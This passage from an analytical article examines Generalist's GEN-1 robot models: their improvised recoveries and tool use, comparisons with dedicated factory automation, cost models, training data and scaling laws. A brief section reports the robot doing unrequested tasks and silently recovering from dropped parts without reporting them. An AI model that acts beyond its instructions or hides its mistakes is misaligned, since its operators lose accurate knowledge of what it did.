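the distance from the recovery x to the most similar recording xᵢ. If that distance were much larger than for the robot's ordinary movements, the recovery would be unusual in a measurable sense, though the answer would depend on what f treats as similar. A stronger test would remove every recording in which people pass small objects between their hands, train the model again and see whether the mid-air turn survives. Retraining is expensive, but a smaller model might do. Generalist published neither test for GEN-1.

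Generalist also did not publish how often the recoveries work. A tester could measure this by knocking the washer askew by a set angle a hundred times and counting the recoveries. Without such a count, the clips show that the robot can recover, but not that it usually does, and Barry himself speaks of "glimpses". *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* raises the concern that Generalist's approach may resemble a finely made rifle that jams when conditions are imperfect. The recoveries are the best evidence against this so far, but the company chooses which clips to show.

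### The banana and the dustpan

Generalist went further with GEN-1.5, the August 2026 model that can also attempt a task after a single demonstration. The team trained the model on five minutes of recordings of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with other objects. The robot swept with a banana when given one, but it used a dustpan to lift the block into the bowl. Li describes one version in which the robot pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand, carried them over and tipped them in.

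The banana is the weaker example, because it is shaped roughly like a brush and the same movement works with both. With the dustpan, the robot needed a different series of contacts, which it can't have copied from the five minutes of sweeping. Generalist says that, to the best of its knowledge, the pretraining data doesn't contain a dustpan "used this way" either. It supports this with the closest matches from a "nearest neighbor language search" over 1,891,392 scenes, which bear little resemblance to the task.

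The search tool that Generalist showed with GEN-0 matched a typed description against the text labels of recordings. A network turned the labels into lists of numbers so that labels with similar meanings lay close together, and the tool displayed videos from the region nearest the description. If the August search worked in a similar way, it is good evidence that the collection holds no large group of scenes labelled as scooping blocks into bowls with a dustpan, so the team probably didn't accidentally train the model on this trick.

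The search is much weaker evidence about movements. A cook who pushes chopped onions onto a board, lifts it and tips them into a pan does nearly what the robot did, but the label would include "onions", not "dustpan". Emptying a dustpan into a bin, which is its ordinary use, is even closer. A label may also leave out a few seconds of scooping in the middle of a longer chore.

The number of scenes makes this last problem worse. If 1,891,392 scenes cover half a million hours, the figure for GEN-1, each averages about 16 minutes, and one label has to summarise everything a pair of hands did in that time. If each scene lasts 30 seconds, the labels can be more precise, but the search covers less than 16,000 hours, or about 3% of the half million. Generalist doesn't give the length of a scene or the total hours for GEN-1.5.

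Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, says the model can use tools it "has never seen before", which goes beyond Generalist's own claim. Generalist says only that the tools were absent from the five minutes of task data and that it knows of no pretraining data in which a dustpan is used this way. A fairer reading is that the model combined familiar movements, such as pushing, lifting and tipping, in an order that nobody had recorded for this task. That is still impressive, and most human improvisation may be no more than this. Generalist shows example runs with the two tools but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the model can use them.

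GEN-1.5 behaved similarly in other examples. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot moved it aside before putting the block in. When a Lego brick stuck to one gripper, the robot pulled it off with the other. A model trained to open a jar with one hand sometimes used two.

### When nobody asked for it

Sometimes the robot also put the paper back on the bowl. Models that Generalist had trained only to put one block into one bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour or category. In a car plant, sorting parts this way could ruin a kit, which is meant to keep different parts together.

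Generalist acknowledged the problem in its April post. It wrote that success in robotics depends on the task and the user, and that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. The company therefore considers improvised behaviour "at times a liability" and wants better methods of alignment, by which it means steering the model towards what users want.

The robot's ways of recovering from mistakes could cause problems in some settings. Shaking a bag is harmless to a soft toy but could break a glass vial. A washer may lose some of its coating when the robot pushes it against a slit. Some manufacturers would rather scrap a part that has fallen than fit it to a car, but they wouldn't know about the fall if the robot picked the part up and carried on without reporting it.

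Even rare mistakes of this kind can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a robot fills 1,000 trays, slips on ten of them and corrects nine of the slips itself. If a worker would need half a minute to fix each one, the robot saves four and a half minutes of work. But if it also rearranges one correctly filled tray, and that error stops the assembly line for five minutes, the plant would have been better off without the improvisation.

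Adding a movement, as Barry did with the hose, is easier than removing an unwanted habit. A recording shows the robot what to do but doesn't include the instruction "Don't do that," as Barry puts it. His team doesn't want to delete the whole data set to get rid of one habit, so it is looking for ways to steer the model.

More training on the task may suppress some of these behaviors. Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 improvises more when it has had fewer training steps on a task, presumably because it stays closer to its broad pretraining. If so, the training that makes a robot predictable at one job also leaves it with fewer ways to respond when a washer slips.

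## How earlier automation handles the same jobs

Dedicated automation is machinery that engineers design or program for one product and a controlled layout. It is reliable because it prevents surprises. If every washer arrives the same way up in the same place, the machine rarely has to recover from a slip. The approach has spread widely. Factories worldwide now use 5 million robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association (The Robot Report, *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide*, 2026).

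In its April post, Generalist claims for GEN-1 "a level of generality that is impossible to match with traditional automation". The claim is about how many different jobs one system can do. Earlier machines could already handle boxes and flat laundry, and could mostly handle small rigid parts, though a viewer of the videos could easily think otherwise. Servicing vacuum cleaners comes closest to being a job that no earlier machine could do.

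### Boxes

A machine called a case erector folds shipping boxes. The boxes arrive as flattened tubes that the box factory has creased and glued along one edge. Suction cups grip one wall and pull, and the tube opens into a rectangle. Bars then fold the bottom flaps inwards, always in the same order, and a roller presses tape over the seam. The machine supports several walls at once, so the half-built box can't lean over as it might between two grippers.

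Other machines start from a flat sheet. A plunger pushes the sheet through a frame, and the edges of the frame fold up the walls of the box.

Pearson's *Case Erector* gives a top speed of 50 cases a minute. Eastey's *ERX-15* describes a machine that makes up to 15 a minute from a hopper of 200 flat cases, which somebody has to refill about every 13 minutes at full speed. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or five a minute. The comparison is rough because the boxes differ in design, but dedicated machines are clearly faster.

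But the machine needs flat boxes of one known size, all stacked the same way. Packaging Digest's *Case erector cuts set-up time by almost half* describes a model on which an operator changes the size by loosening hand cranks, sliding the guides until they touch the new box and tightening the cranks again. Other machines adjust themselves. In the one described in Packaging World's *BluePrint Automation*, a text written by the supplier, motors make the three adjustments and a controller stores the settings for each size. It accepts boxes from about 25 × 16 × 17.5 cm to 60 × 40 × 65 cm.

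Dedicated machines can handle more than one product. Rockwell Automation, which sells controls for packaging machines, quotes an equipment specialist who says that manufacturers commonly run eight to ten packaging variants a day. On a line that produces 240 cartons a minute, switching from 12 cartons per case to six doubles the number of cases needed, from 20 to 40 a minute. One machine that Rockwell Automation describes handles about 60 cartons a minute and either changes its own settings or shows the operator which dials to adjust. These machines switch easily between rectangular boxes of different sizes, but they can't switch from boxes to phones.

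Robotics researchers had also worked on cartons long before GEN-1. Balaguer and Carpin cite work from 2000 that treated a carton as rigid panels joined by creases, which lets a program calculate where each panel will go.

### Laundry

Industrial laundries fold sheets and towels far faster than any robot arm. Kannegiesser's *When Time is of the Essence* advertises a folding machine that handles up to 1,800 sheets an hour, or one every two seconds. The smaller machine in B&C Technologies' *IF Series Commercial Feeder-Ironer-Folder* passes linen over a heated cylinder, then uses blasts of air to push it into rollers, which reverse direction to fold it. The towel folder in MedicalExpo's *Fully automatic folding, sorting and stacking of towels* measures each towel and folds it with mechanical blades. It has 99 programs, each with three sizes.

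On a moving belt, a spread-out towel has a known shape, and these machines need little more than its length. A sensor can measure that as

L = vt,

where v is the speed of the belt and t the time the towel takes to pass. If the belt moves at half a metre a second and the towel takes two seconds, the towel is one metre long, and the blade should strike at 50 cm. The crumpled T-shirt of the earlier example took about 21,000 numbers to describe.

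Each laundry-folding machine typically needs an employee to feed it and smooth the laundry, according to the robot manufacturer FANUC. Equipment makers have simplified this work but not eliminated it. With the feeder in Jensen's *Express Pro*, operators find a sheet's approximate centre instead of its corners, and each can feed more than 600 pieces an hour.

Robots had begun to take over the feeding before GEN-1. According to IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023), a Bavarian laundry has used a system called VELUM since November 2022. VELUM, made by the Munich company Sewts, combines two FANUC arms with a 3D camera and software that finds seams and corners. The Technical University of Munich's *Start-up sewts succeeds with AI-based industrial robots* describes one arm pulling an item out of a container and dropping it on a conveyor belt, where a second arm grips it a few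 metres further on. The system handles 500 to 600 textiles an hour, about as many as a human operator. One of Sewts' founders says it pays for itself in one and a half to two and a half years.

Robots could do useful work with crumpled cloth before 2026. VELUM is the best example, but it only feeds towels and similar items to a machine that folds them. Shirt-folding machines generally need a worker to lay out each shirt. In GEN-1's T-shirt run, the robot arms folded the shirts themselves, without a folding machine.

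### Parts in known positions

A bowl feeder turns a heap of small rigid parts into an orderly line. A worker pours the parts, say a few thousand washers, into a metal bowl with a track that spirals up its inner wall. The bowl stands on slanted springs, and an electromagnet shakes it, so that the track moves up and forwards, then down and back. The washers travel forwards with the track, and if it drops away fast enough they lose contact with it and land a little further along. This happens when

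4π²f²A > g,

where f is the number of vibrations per second, A the height of the movement above its midpoint and g the acceleration of gravity. At 60 vibrations a second, A only has to exceed 0.07 mm, so the washers appear to glide uphill.

Toolmakers shape the track so that only parts in the right position reach the top. A bar set slightly higher than one washer pushes off any washer that lies on another. For less symmetrical parts, a gap or ledge drops those facing the wrong way back into the bowl, where they start the climb again. If 200 parts a minute reach the gap or ledge and one in four faces the right way, the feeder delivers 50 a minute. It can therefore work reliably even though three in four parts fall back on each pass, and it needs no camera.

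The shape of the track suits one part or a few similar ones, so a different part usually needs a new track or a new bowl. Rubber belts are poorly suited to these bowls because they bend and hook onto each other.

For larger objects, engineers use fixtures, which are rigid holders with stops. Three points under a rigid part, two along one side and one at the end are enough to fix its position and orientation. A robot can then replay the same path every time. Since the 1970s, engineers have used springy mounts for tight fits. These let a part shift and tilt slightly when it touches the edge of a hole, so the robot doesn't need to correct a small error itself.

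A conventional robot could do most of the other GEN-1 jobs if it had feeders and fixtures. Packing blocks is the easiest. Packing phones is feasible if each phone arrives in a tray with shaped recesses and a fixture holds the case, but a phone model with different dimensions would need new holders.

How well earlier automation suits kitting depends on how much the kits vary. If every tray takes the same ten rigid parts, ten feeders and a few programmed arms can fill it. The assembly station described earlier used five parts in six versions each, so automating its kits this way would take 30 feeders, most of them idle at any moment. Handling a soft belt would still take a person or a special mechanism.

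Servicing used vacuum cleaners is the job least suited to earlier automation. The cleaners may arrive dirty or worn, and a service centre may receive many models. A fixture can hold one model in place, and a mechanism could peel off its pads if they were always in the same condition. An engineer could build a machine for one model that arrives in large numbers, but would have trouble justifying one for a mixture of models.

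### Where earlier machines failed

In 2010, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to have a robot fold towels without a person spreading them out first. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) describes how the two-armed robot picked a towel from a heap and turned it slowly in front of two cameras until the software found two neighbouring corners. It then folded the towel on a table, smoothing it after each fold. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials, with towels it had not handled before.

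Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, the doctoral student who led the work with Pieter Abbeel, said that robots could already fold a towel from a known starting position with standard manufacturing techniques. The bottleneck was getting the towel into that position, which laundries left to people. The Berkeley robot could do this reliably but far too slowly. Michigan Public (2015) reports that it took 20 minutes per towel, which the team later reduced to a minute and a half. At the original speed, 50 towels would take almost 17 hours, while an operator who feeds 600 pieces an hour gets through 50 in five minutes.

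Twelve years later, Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues (2022) reported in *SpeedFolding* that earlier cloth-folding systems managed only three to six folds an hour. Their own two-armed robot started with a crumpled T-shirt, flung it flat, dragged out the wrinkles and folded it along lines that a person had specified. It succeeded in 14 of 15 trials (93%) and completed about 31 folds an hour. Its neural network learned from 4,300 actions on a single shirt, which took about 20 hours to collect and label.

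The experiment also shows why speed and reliability are hard to separate. If a successful fold takes t seconds and a share p of attempts succeed, the robot produces roughly

3,600p/t

folded shirts an hour, provided that failures take about as long as successes. One quick folding trick took 97 seconds when it worked, compared with 109 for the standard method. But it worked in only 8 of 15 trials, so the output fell to about 20 shirts an hour. Another method reached 41 an hour by combining the last fling with the first fold, but it needed the dimensions of the shirt in advance. As with the case erector, knowing the product made the machine faster.

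The success rate dropped to 80% with a T-shirt of a different colour and stiffness. The network couldn't tell when a towel was flat enough to fold, so the team had to add 20 pictures of smoothed towels and retrain it. Fifteen trials per test are too few to measure such differences precisely, but the need to retrain for towels shows how closely the system depended on the shape it had learned.

Companies that tried to sell folding machines for the home did worse. Seven Dreamers, a Tokyo company, showed a prototype of its Laundroid in 2015 and planned to charge ¥1.85 million, about $16,000. The Japan Times (2019) reports that the company raised more than ¥10 billion but filed for bankruptcy in April 2019 with debts of ¥2.2 billion, before selling any machines. Engadget (2019) describes an original plan to wash, dry, iron and fold in one cabinet, and a simpler version that would only fold and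 sort. According to Geekspin's *Japanese folding laundry machine maker has gone bankrupt* (2019), a single shirt could take up to ten minutes. The company's spokesman said that it had been difficult to bring the machine up to a satisfactory level, so money may not have been the only problem.

The Israeli company FoldiMate promised much higher speeds. In January 2019, CTech reported the company's claim that a prototype could fold about 25 items in under five minutes, or one every 12 seconds. The user had to clip each garment to the machine, so a person again did the part that had slowed down the Berkeley robot. According to the *FoldiMate* entry in StartupIM's database of start-ups, the company raised $8.3 million and closed in August 2021.

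*Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) describes a newer home robot that takes 30 to 90 minutes, presumably for a load of laundry, while remote staff correct its mistakes. Specialised robots have made more progress in industrial laundries. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a machine from the French company Gobano folded white towels from a heap throughout an 18-hour shift, with a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's output. Gobano's result came eight months after GEN-1 and shows that a robot built for one kind of towel can still be a sensible product.

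Tesla built a machine with a vision system to place soft fibreglass mats on the battery packs of its Model 3. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the machine "flufferbot". Korosec (2018), in *Elon Musk Was Weirder Than Usual on Tesla's Earnings Call*, quotes him as saying that "machines are not good at picking up pieces of fluff." According to Live Science, the machine held up production until Tesla removed it.

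The Model 3 was a promising candidate for dedicated automation. Tesla planned to build 5,000 cars a week, all with the same body frame, so it could spread the cost of a machine over a very large number of mats. The machine failed anyway because it couldn't handle the material well enough.

Tesla, often cited as a company that automated too much, told shareholders that it had added "too much automation too quickly" (Tesla, 2018). In what it called a temporary change, it returned some work to people in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials and two steps of final assembly. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk agreed at the time that the company had automated too much. But Tesla also said that automation had been very successful in most of Model 3 production, including body welding and the installation of seats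 and wheels. It did not blame soft materials for all of the steps it returned to people.

### What a change of product costs

A dedicated machine can be fast and reliable and still be a bad investment if the product changes too soon. The cost of handling one unit is roughly

c = F/N + h/r,

where F is the cost of preparing for a new product, N the number of units before the product changes, h the hourly cost of running the equipment and r the number of units it handles per hour. Preparation includes designing fixtures, making tools, programming and testing.

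The following figures are assumptions to show how the calculation works. Suppose a dedicated machine costs $50,000 to prepare for a new product and handles 900 units an hour, while a robot costs $2,000 to retrain and handles 300 units an hour. Both cost $18 an hour to run, including their purchase price spread over their working life. A worker costs $30 an hour, also handles 300 units an hour and needs no preparation. Most of the $2,000 would pay for an engineer, computing and tests, and only a small part for the hour or so of robot data that GEN-1 needs for a task.

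| Units before the product changes | Worker, cost per unit | Retrained robot, cost per unit | Dedicated machine, cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 cents | 26 cents | 502 cents |
| 100,000 | 10 cents | 8 cents | 52 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 10 cents | 6.2 cents | 7 cents |
| 5,000,000 | 10 cents | 6 cents | 3 cents |

On these assumptions, the robot is cheaper than the worker above 50,000 units and cheaper than the dedicated machine below 1.2 million. At 300 units an hour, that range is one to 24 weeks of continuous work. If retraining cost $500, the robot would become cheaper than the worker at 12,500 units, and if it cost $10,000, at 250,000.

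If the robot fails once in a hundred units and a worker spends a minute fixing each failure, the labor adds half a cent per unit and raises the threshold from 50,000 to about 57,000.

For ordinary shipping boxes, the comparison favours the older machines much more. A factory that already has an adjustable case erector doesn't spend $50,000 on each new size. If an operator needs ten minutes to reset it, costing $5 in wages and $3 in lost machine time, a run of only 1,000 boxes has a running cost of 2.8 cents per box instead of 2 cents. The robot's is 6 cents, even if it has already learned the box. A factory with enough boxes within the machine's range would have little reason to replace its case erector with GEN-1.

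A factory with less work of each kind might fold boxes for only two hours of an eight-hour shift, leaving the case erector idle for the other six. Assuming that most of the machine's hourly cost is its purchase price, each working hour would cost about four times as much, and the cost per box would rise from 2 cents to about 8. A robot that folds boxes for two hours, packs phones for three and fills kits for the rest of the shift would still cost about 6 cents per box, and the factory wouldn't have to buy separate machines for the phones and kits.

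Factories already use machines that fold boxes faster than GEN-1. GEN-1's novelty is that one pretrained network with a pair of ordinary arms can take on many changing jobs with little setup for each. The savings depend on the full cost of switching between jobs, including new fixtures and testing, and Generalist has not published that cost.

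## How GEN-1 was trained for these tasks

How easily a pair of robot arms can switch from folding boxes to packing phones depends on how much of its earlier training carries over. Generalist names the stages of that training in its April post and gives some of the quantities, but describes few of the methods.

### Recording people's hands

The recordings come from data hands, camera-equipped pincers that people strap to their wrists. FutureParty, quoting Forbes, says they collect "visual and sensory data" but doesn't specify which senses. Mitchell traces the idea to the Universal Manipulation Interface, a project by Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute in which people used hand-operated grippers while GoPro cameras filmed.

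Systems of this kind turn manual work into training data roughly as follows. A person picks up a washer with the pincer while a camera films the fingertips. Software compares successive frames, often using a motion sensor as well, to work out how the pincer moved between them. It represents each movement as seven numbers per hand: six for the change in position and orientation, and one for the opening of the pincer. The network learns to predict these numbers from the pictures. Because the robot's gripper matches the pincer, the same numbers can serve as commands, which ordinary control software converts into joint angles. Generalist hasn't said how its own conversion works.

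Film of a bare hand is harder to use than recordings from data hands. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, points out that such film shows what people are trying to do but not the forces at the joints, the feel of the object or the limits of a particular gripper. Someone also has to translate the movements of five fingers into movements for two. People using data hands do this as they work, for example by finding a way to peel a potato with pincers, but the recordings can't include anything that requires five fingers.

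When Generalist announced GEN-0 in November 2025, it had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours, which is consistent with adding about 11,000 a week.

Half a million hours is about 57 years of continuous recording. If the recordings contain 100 movements a second, as the robot's output does, they contain about 180 billion movements in total. For comparison, the language model GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). But a hand barely moves in a hundredth of a second, so most of the recorded movements nearly repeat the one before.

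Generalist calls this the world's largest data set of its kind, which was plausible in April. The largest open collection of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. In July, Generalist still put its total at more than half a million hours. By November 2026, however, Nvidia had a million hours of human demonstrations, of which it released 100,000, as O'Shei reports.

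The company has also given conflicting accounts of where the recordings came from. In the GEN-0 post, Generalist wrote that "1,000s of data collection devices and robots" supplied its data. Five months later, it said it had trained the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 "without any robot data". Both statements could be true if the robots supplied only the task-specific recordings for later training, but Generalist doesn't explain. If the first stage did include robot data, GEN-1 would already have been trained on some arm movements, and the hour of robot data per task would be less remarkable.

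### Why not steer the robots instead?

Most robot companies have collected examples by teleoperation. Potter says its main advantage is that the recordings match what the robot can do, because the robot itself made the movements. But every recording requires a robot and an operator, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

A robot steered by a person for 2,000 hours a year would take 250 years to record half a million hours, so 250 robots could do it in one year. If only a quarter of the recordings were usable, it would take 1,000 robots, which a well-funded company could afford. Getting them into thousands of homes, bakeries and warehouses would be harder, whereas a person with a pair of pincers can walk into any of these places.

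Generalist argues for hand-held recording devices over teleoperation mainly because they capture better movements. A teleoperator sees the result of each movement after a delay and feels little or no contact, so they plan every step deliberately, placing one finger at a time. The recorded movements are stiff, and a network trained to imitate them produces stiff movements too. Playing the recordings back faster doesn't solve the problem, because dropped objects still fall at the same speed. People using a light hand-held device can feel the forces, and after a few minutes they react without thinking about the device. Generalist says the people who make its recordings have knitted and painted miniatures with these devices.

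Simulation would be cheaper still, because a computer can generate years of practice in hours. It works well for walking, but handling objects is harder to simulate. In one of the larger attempts, described by Understanding AI, a group at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model on 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 virtual scenes, and a real robot could then put an apple on a plate. The researchers left out insertion and soft objects such as cloth, the hard parts of packing phones and folding shirts, because simulators don't reproduce them well enough.

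### The missing sense of touch

The best-known objection to teaching robots handwork from recordings came half a year before GEN-1, from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robot Baxter. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that robots trained this way will lack the information that matters most. Brooks was criticizing Tesla and Figure, which planned to train their humanoid robots on video of people at work.

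Brooks says that in machine learning's successes with speech, images and text, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that preserves what people need. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands with methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep voices intelligible. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. People have never had to record, transmit and replay it, so nobody knows which parts a recording must keep. He concludes that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data."

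He supports this with evidence of how much people rely on touch. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

Missing touch data could harm a network that learns to fit the washer into its slot. Suppose the washer catches as often on the left wall as on the right, and the two cases look the same on camera. A person feels the difference and moves the washer 1 mm right in the first case and 1 mm left in the second. If the recording leaves out the force, the network is trained on identical images paired with opposite movements. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is then no sideways movement, so the robot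 pushes the washer straight ahead into the wall.

Hand-held devices solve only half of this problem. They let the person feel the washer catch, so the recording contains the right correction, but it may not contain the sensation that prompted it. Generalist hasn't disclosed whether its devices also measure force. The network may have other ways to tell the two cases apart. When a gripper meets resistance, the arm lags slightly behind its commanded position, and the joint sensors can pick up some of that lag. A model whose input includes the last few seconds can also detect that the gripper pushed and the washer didn't move.

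Some of the six tasks test the objection more than others. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force, only an opening and closing grip, and precision of 1 to 3 cm, so a robot can do it by sight. The 86 shirts therefore don't contradict anything Brooks wrote. Packing phones and peeling pads off vacuum cleaners are harder to reconcile with his objection, because GEN-1 learned both using two-finger grippers without anything like a fingertip's thousand sensors, and Generalist reports 99% success.

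These results show that some contact-heavy jobs need much less touch than Brooks's argument suggests. They don't refute his main claim, which concerns hands that match a person's across all manual work. The match experiment also supports both sides, since the woman did eventually light the match, using her eyes, the remaining feeling in her hand and several attempts. Robots that recover from their slips work in much the same way, which may be enough for many factory jobs.

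Brooks also questions what the network learns, since most such systems map current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Generalist doesn't say whether GEN-1 forms anything like a plan.

### Pretraining and the scaling law

Generalist could process 6.85 years (about 60,000 hours) of recordings a day when it pretrained GEN-0. At that rate, one pass through half a million hours would take a little over eight days. Generalist has not disclosed how many passes it used to train GEN-1, how many parameters the model has or how much computing the training took.

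Generalist tested which recordings are most useful by training versions of GEN-0 on eight collections. Some showed specific tasks, some showed people doing whatever they liked, and some fell in between. Prediction errors differed by less than 5% between the best and worst collections. Generalist concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but it doesn't give the number of hours in each collection, so outsiders can't separate the effects of quality and diversity from the effect of volume.

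It also measured reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises predicted movements that are unlike any recorded from people. When people can pass a cup on either side, for example, a network that predicts the average path steers into the cup, although its average error may be low. One mixture of collections had the highest prediction error on two of the three groups of tasks, but also the lowest divergence on two. Generalist says that models with high error and low divergence tend to retain several ways of doing a task, which can help when the robot later learns by trial and error.

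The size of the network mattered more than the choice of data collection. In the GEN-0 experiments, a model with one billion parameters stopped improving early, however much more data it received, which Generalist calls ossification. Models with six and seven billion parameters kept improving. The company measured improvement by prediction error on a long task it had kept out of the training data, so the results alone don't show that a robot with the smaller model would fail. But they suggest that earlier researchers with small networks could have collected far more data and seen little benefit.

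For networks that are large enough, Generalist found a regular relation between the amount of pretraining data and the later error on a task:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α.

Here D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and L(D) is the error in predicting the next movement, measured on unseen examples of the task after post-training. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as data grows. The constant D_c is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1. Generalist fits α and D_c separately for each set of tasks, and holds the amount of task data and post-training fixed.

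Suppose α is 0.1. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93, a fall of 7%. Going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours, with sequences of the same average length, multiplies it by 1.85^(−0.1) ≈ 0.94. To halve the error, Generalist would need 2^(1/0.1) = 1,024 times as much data. If α were 0.3, it would need only about ten times as much. Whether collecting more recordings is a sensible business plan therefore depends on the exponent, because even when the trend is a straight line on a graph, further improvement can require far more data.

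The formula must eventually fail, because it predicts that the error approaches zero as data grows. Two people who see the same shirt may reach for different corners, and the network can't predict which one a given person will pick, however much data it has. Engineers often add a constant to such formulas to represent this remaining error. Generalist uses its formula, which has no such constant, to extrapolate to a billion movement sequences for handling clothes. That is reliable only if the error at that point is still well above the minimum.

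The law also doesn't explain most of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. The amount of data nearly doubled, while the average success rate on three tasks rose from 64% to 99%. Slightly reducing the error in each movement can prevent many failures in a long task, so a modest fall in L may have had a large effect. But Generalist also made other changes, including to the pretraining algorithm, the post-training and the way the network runs on the robot. It hasn't published a test that adds these changes one at a time.

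### One hour of robot data

After pretraining, GEN-1 can predict what a person using pincers will do next, but it has never controlled a robot arm, so it has to learn to control the robot and do the task at the same time. If each attempt takes half a minute, an hour of robot data contains about 120 examples.

The most successful GEN-0 models were trained on much more task data than GEN-1. Generalist had post-trained GEN-0 models on either 5.6 hours or more than 550 hours of task data. Different people recorded the pretraining data and the task data, in different places, and the people who compared the robots didn't know which model was running. Even with only 5.6 hours of task data, more pretraining led to more successes. But the highest success rates, up to 99% in certain cases, came from models with both the full pretraining and the larger amount of task data.

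Generalist's robots had already reached 99% on something by November 2025. In April, they needed less task data to get there, though how much less depends on how one reads the older figures. The company had post-trained GEN-0 on 16 sets of tasks at once. If the hours were spread evenly over those sets, 5.6 hours is 21 minutes each and 550 hours is about 34 hours each. The best GEN-0 models would then have used about 34 times as much data as GEN-1's single hour, not 550 times. Generalist's own direct comparison shows a smaller reduction. The company says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and training steps.

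"One hour of robot data" may also leave out some of the work. When Generalist adapted GEN-1 to new tools in July, people first recorded themselves using each tool for between two and 80 hours, mechanical engineer Samantha Castellanos told Mitchell. The team then ran the model on a robot and collected between four and 80 minutes of robot data. Generalist doesn't say whether people also made recordings specially for the April phone and vacuum cleaner tasks. If they did, the hour is a fair measure of the robot time a new task requires, but not of the labour.

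### Learning from trial and error

A network that copies people perfectly is only as good and as fast as they were. Generalist says GEN-1 can finish tasks faster than the people who demonstrated them, and attributes this partly to learning from experience. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring movements more likely.

A common way to reward speed is to let the value of success shrink with time. If a robot succeeds with probability p after T seconds, its average score is

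J = pγ^T,

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a certain success after 30 seconds is worth 0.74 and one after 20 seconds 0.82. The robot therefore gains by speeding up, but only as long as it still succeeds in more than about 90% of attempts. This formula is a textbook example, and the score that Generalist uses is undisclosed.

Trial and error works badly when a robot has no prior training. In a 2017 study that Understanding AI describes, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded it only for driving the nail, it never learned, because its random movements never succeeded. With extra points for intermediate steps such as touching the hammer, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and with better technique.

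GEN-1 begins its practice with far more competence than 25 demonstrations provide, and can probably complete most attempts from the start, which would make practice quick. But Generalist doesn't say how many attempts each robot made, who or what judged them, or whether they count towards the hour of robot data. A robot that practises alone overnight costs little in wages, but that would be too slow for a customer who wants a new task by the afternoon. The company also lists "multimodal human guidance" among its methods, without explaining what people do.

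### Acting while the network computes

A robot's surroundings can change while its network computes, as when a shirt keeps sliding, whereas a question stays the same while a language model works on the answer. If one pass through the network takes a fifth of a second, a gripper moving at half a metre a second travels 10 cm in that time. At 100 commands a second, the arm needs 20 commands before the network's new output arrives.

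The simplest remedy is for the robot to stop and wait while the network computes its next movements. If it pauses for a fifth of a second after each second of movement, every task takes 20% longer. Many systems avoid these pauses by predicting a short run of movements and computing the next run while the robot carries out the first part of the current one. The new run then has to join smoothly onto the old one, even though the network computed it from slightly outdated images.

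Generalist addresses this with a method it calls Harmonic Reasoning, which trains the model to think and act at the same time instead of alternating between the two. In GEN-0, sensor readings and movement commands formed separate streams that didn't have to keep in step, so a late camera image didn't have to delay the next command. Generalist says that GEN-1 uses "an evolution" of this method, along with new ways of managing the network's memory so that it runs in real time. It doesn't report the delay or compare performance with and without the method, so although the approach is plausible, there is little public evidence of how much it contributes.

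### Starting from a language model

Generalist trained GEN-1 almost entirely from scratch, whereas most competing models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on earlier training with images and text. Generalist calls that earlier training a "crutch" for companies that lack physical data. A company with enough data can design every part of the network for handling objects, instead of working around decisions others made for captioning photographs.

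Two weeks after GEN-1, Physical Intelligence released the strongest case for the other approach. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model built on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. GEN-1 and π0.7 differ at every stage.

| | GEN-1 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | About 99% of parameters from scratch | A 4-billion-parameter image-and-text model, plus 860 million parameters for movement |
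| Broad training data | Over half a million hours of human handwork | Many kinds of robots, their failures included, plus videos of people and web data |
| Training for a new task | About an hour of robot data | None in the main tests |

A network trained on both good and bad attempts will imitate both, so the π0.7 researchers labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model learns what a bad attempt looks like, and at run time the user asks for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. Such labels could have helped Barry's team, who accidentally taught robots to miss an object before grasping it. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates images of how the scene should look a few moments later, and π0.7 then tries to make the scene match.

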